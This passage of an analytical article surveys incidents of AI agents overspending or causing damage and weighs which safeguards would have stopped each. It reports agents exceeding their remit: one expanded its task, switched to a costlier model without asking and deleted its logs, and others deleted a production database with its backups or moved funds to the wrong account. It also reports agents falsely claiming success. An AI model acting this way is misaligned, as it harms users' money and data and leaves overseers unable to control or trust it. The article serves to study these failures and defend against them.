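Users without automatic top-ups lost their allowance instead of money. The forum post *GPT-5.6* describes a Codex session on 29 July 2026 that restarted 76 times, made 25,000 calls and used up the author's whole allowance for the period without producing any results. The author had run larger jobs earlier that month without trouble, and suspects that the app kept alternating between restarting and summarising its history. This fits the logs the author examined, but nobody has confirmed it.

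The session averaged about 330 calls between restarts. If each restart reset the counter, a limit of 500 calls might never have triggered. A limit on restarts would have stopped the session much sooner. Durable execution could have helped if each restart was losing finished work. But if the interrupted step was causing the crash, resuming from it would have caused another crash.

A month earlier, a fault in OpenAI's own software affected many users at once. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that from 25 June some developers lost their entire Codex allowance after sending one message. OpenAI found several causes, including automatic code reviews that ran too often, tasks that split into unnecessary subtasks, and background retries. Some of the apparent use was a counting error, because requests that never finished could appear in the usage record. OpenAI withdrew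 the changes responsible and restored users' allowances.

Users' instructions and turn limits would not have applied to those background jobs. Only OpenAI could have limited the retries or counted the extra reviews and subtasks against the user's original request. The allowance limited the damage, but users had to stop working when it ran out.

Codex's "goal mode", in which the software restarts the model until it reaches a set goal, can also use up an allowance while the agent waits. According to Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026), the software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and asks it to check again to prove that it is still waiting. For each check, the model rereads a history of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. The average goal-mode session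 therefore used about 72 times as many input tokens as the average session without it.

Some of that difference is probably legitimate, because people use goal mode for long tasks. The source is also a consultancy that sells help with agents. A simple remedy is the same waiting tool that a harness can provide for a slow build. It would prevent all of these repeated checks, whereas a token limit would end the task along with the wait.

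### 826 child tasks, on one website's word

The most expensive incident, at an estimated $78,000, has the weakest evidence. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a user asked Codex to check the interface of one product module on 10 July 2026. The agent reportedly started 826 child tasks, switched to a more expensive model without asking, and expanded the job to login systems, audits and release work. The user had no spending limits or alerts, and the agent had deleted most of its logs.

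Cross says that someone disclosed the incident publicly on 26 September but doesn't say who or where. No invoice appears in the article, and this is the same writer who named the wrong operator in the DN42 case. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. One group of 104 child tasks supposedly recorded 147.9 billion tokens. At dev112's average price of about $7.30 per million, that group alone would have cost

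147,900 million-token units × $7.30 ≈ $1.08 million

Caching could explain much of the gap, and the local counters may also have counted the same text several times. The $78,000 figure is an estimate of unknown origin, and the story should count as unconfirmed.

A limit on turns for each child would have done little against 826 children. The tasks had different subjects, so a detector for identical calls would probably have missed them. A single limit shared by the parent and all its children would have worked. At the reported average of $94 per child, a limit of 20 children would have held the cost to about $1,900. A rule that the agent must ask before changing models would have made each task cost less, but it would not have reduced the number of tasks.

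*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a better sourced example, in which a single prompt kept Anthropic's coding agent busy for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived child agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about two thirds. What a user counts as one turn can therefore involve a very large amount of work, though the token total doesn't show whether any of that work was repeated or useless.

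### Duplicate payments, floods of messages and the $47,000 loop

None of the incidents above involved a customer paying twice for one debt. Reports from early 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run continuously on a user's computer, describe financial losses with other causes. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, attributes unexpected costs in China to agents that kept running and gives no example of a repeated payment.

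Another list, agentrisk.pages.dev, includes a case from 14 February 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent that was supposed to pay $4 sent $250,000 because it misread the amount. If that happened as described, a maximum amount per payment would have stopped it, but a loop detector or a limit on the number of payments would not have, because the agent made only one payment.

Reports from the same period also describe an OpenClaw agent that sent hundreds of messages, an incident the OECD entry doesn't cover. If the agent was resending one message after lost replies, an idempotency key could have prevented the copies. If it wrote a new message each time, only a limit on messages per recipient or per hour would have helped. Without a log, we can't tell from the number of messages which happened.

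In an anecdote on DZone, an unnamed company's agent called an outside service until the service's rate limit cut off the company's connection, which took down its checkout for 90 minutes. The story is at least plausible. Of the incidents here, this one is the best fit for a circuit breaker or retry budget, because the service was refusing calls. A separate quota for the agent would have kept the checkout running even if the agent had used up its share.

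Developers also often repeat a story, which can't be checked, about several agents that talked in a loop until they had cost $47,000. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), mentions "a $47,000 incident" whose cost a budget could have reduced to $200, but gives no source or details. DZone attaches the same figure to a different story, in which an agent invented $47,000 of expenses. The nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos* is much better evidence that two agents can keep prompting each other to reply, though it used few tokens.

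### What Cyera's collection can be used for

Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used a language model to clean and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 188 incidents in which an AI system did damage at a company with no attacker involved. Their examples are useful, but their totals don't agree.

| What they counted | One figure | Another figure in the same article |
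| --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 188 | 218, if one adds the three main categories |
| Financial harm | 19 in the text | 10 in the chart |
| Deleted data or code | 65 in the text | 69 in the chart |
| Hidden corruption | 23 in the text | 29 in the chart |

Some incidents may belong to two categories, which would explain the first row but not the others. Financial harm accounts for 5% or 10% of the 188 incidents, depending on which figure is used. That category also includes trading losses, so the share caused by repeated actions must be smaller.

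Most of the damage came from single actions. In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups within seconds. In another case, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT (roughly $1,446) into a different trading account. Retry limits don't help in such cases because there are no retries to count. Halamish and Tokarev recommend requiring approval before irreversible actions, which would cover both incidents.

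Cyera also reports that every case of financial harm involved an agent with no limit and no way to break a loop. The dev112 incident, which happened after Cyera finished collecting cases, shows that a limit isn't always enough. Cyera sells data security products, which gives it a reason to emphasise missing controls. The number of reported cases jumped after December 2025, but the data don't show whether this reflects more accidents, more agents or more interest in reporting accidents.

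### Which safeguard fits which incident

Whether an alert could have helped depends on how fast the agent was spending. At their average rates, some agents would have spent $100 much faster than others.

| Incident | Average spending | Time to spend $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 in an hour | 7 seconds |
| DN42 | $6,531 in a day | 22 minutes |
| dev112's scripts | $453 in a day | 5 hours |
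| Albergotti's loop, on its worst days | $100 a day | 1 day |

Albergotti could have waited until the next morning to act on an alert, but the accounting agent would have spent hundreds of dollars in the time it took someone to read one.

The next table gives the author's judgement of what each safeguard would have done. Nobody has tested these safeguards on these incidents. A "hard limit" covers every script, restart and child task, and software checks it before each action. "Narrower access" means the agent never receives a key or permission it doesn't need.

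| Incident | Idempotency key | Retry limit or circuit breaker | Loop detector | Hard limit | Narrower access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting agent | Little effect | Stops it in seconds, if it counts failed corrections per record | Unclear | Stops it in seconds | Protects the ledger but not the budget |
| DN42 servers | Stops duplicate deployments, if Cross is right about them | Stops it after a few deployments | Stops it after a few deployments | Stops it early, if it counts servers | Stops the first large server |
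| dev112's scripts | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops them at the chosen sum | Stops the first request |
| Albergotti's loop | No effect | No effect | Probably stops it on the first day | Stops it at the chosen sum | No effect |
| 25,000 calls and 76 restarts | No effect | Stops it early, if it counts restarts | Unclear | Stops it at the chosen number of calls | No effect |
| Codex faults of June 2026 | Little effect | Reduces the retries only | Unclear | Stops them early, if OpenAI applies it to background jobs | No effect |
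| Waiting in goal mode | No effect | No effect | Stops it within a few checks, and the task too | Stops the task with the waiting | No effect |
| 826 child tasks (unconfirmed) | No effect | No effect | Probably misses it | Stops it at the chosen number of tasks | Prevents the change of model |
| Checkout outage (anecdote) | No effect | Stops it early | Probably stops it early | Stops it early | A separate quota protects the checkout |

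Hard limits look effective in this table partly because of how these incidents became public. In most of them, someone noticed a bill or an empty allowance, and a spending limit is bound to look useful in a sample of overspending. People seldom report runs that a limit stopped after $20, so the sample can't show how often existing limits work. It also can't show how common incidents are, because nobody has counted the runs that went well.

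Idempotency keys look nearly useless for the same reason. If an agent refunds a customer $30 twice, no spike appears on a dashboard, and the customer may not complain. The agent will probably also report success, as most did in LIMBO. Even heavy token use can be hard to trace. In the forum thread *Codex Credits Dissappearing*, an OpenAI employee wrote that one stuck job or series of retries could use tens of millions of tokens, and that neither customers nor the support team could easily identify the job responsible. Those customers at least knew that credits were missing, whereas a company that pays a supplier twice by mistake may not find out until it reconciles its accounts, if ever.
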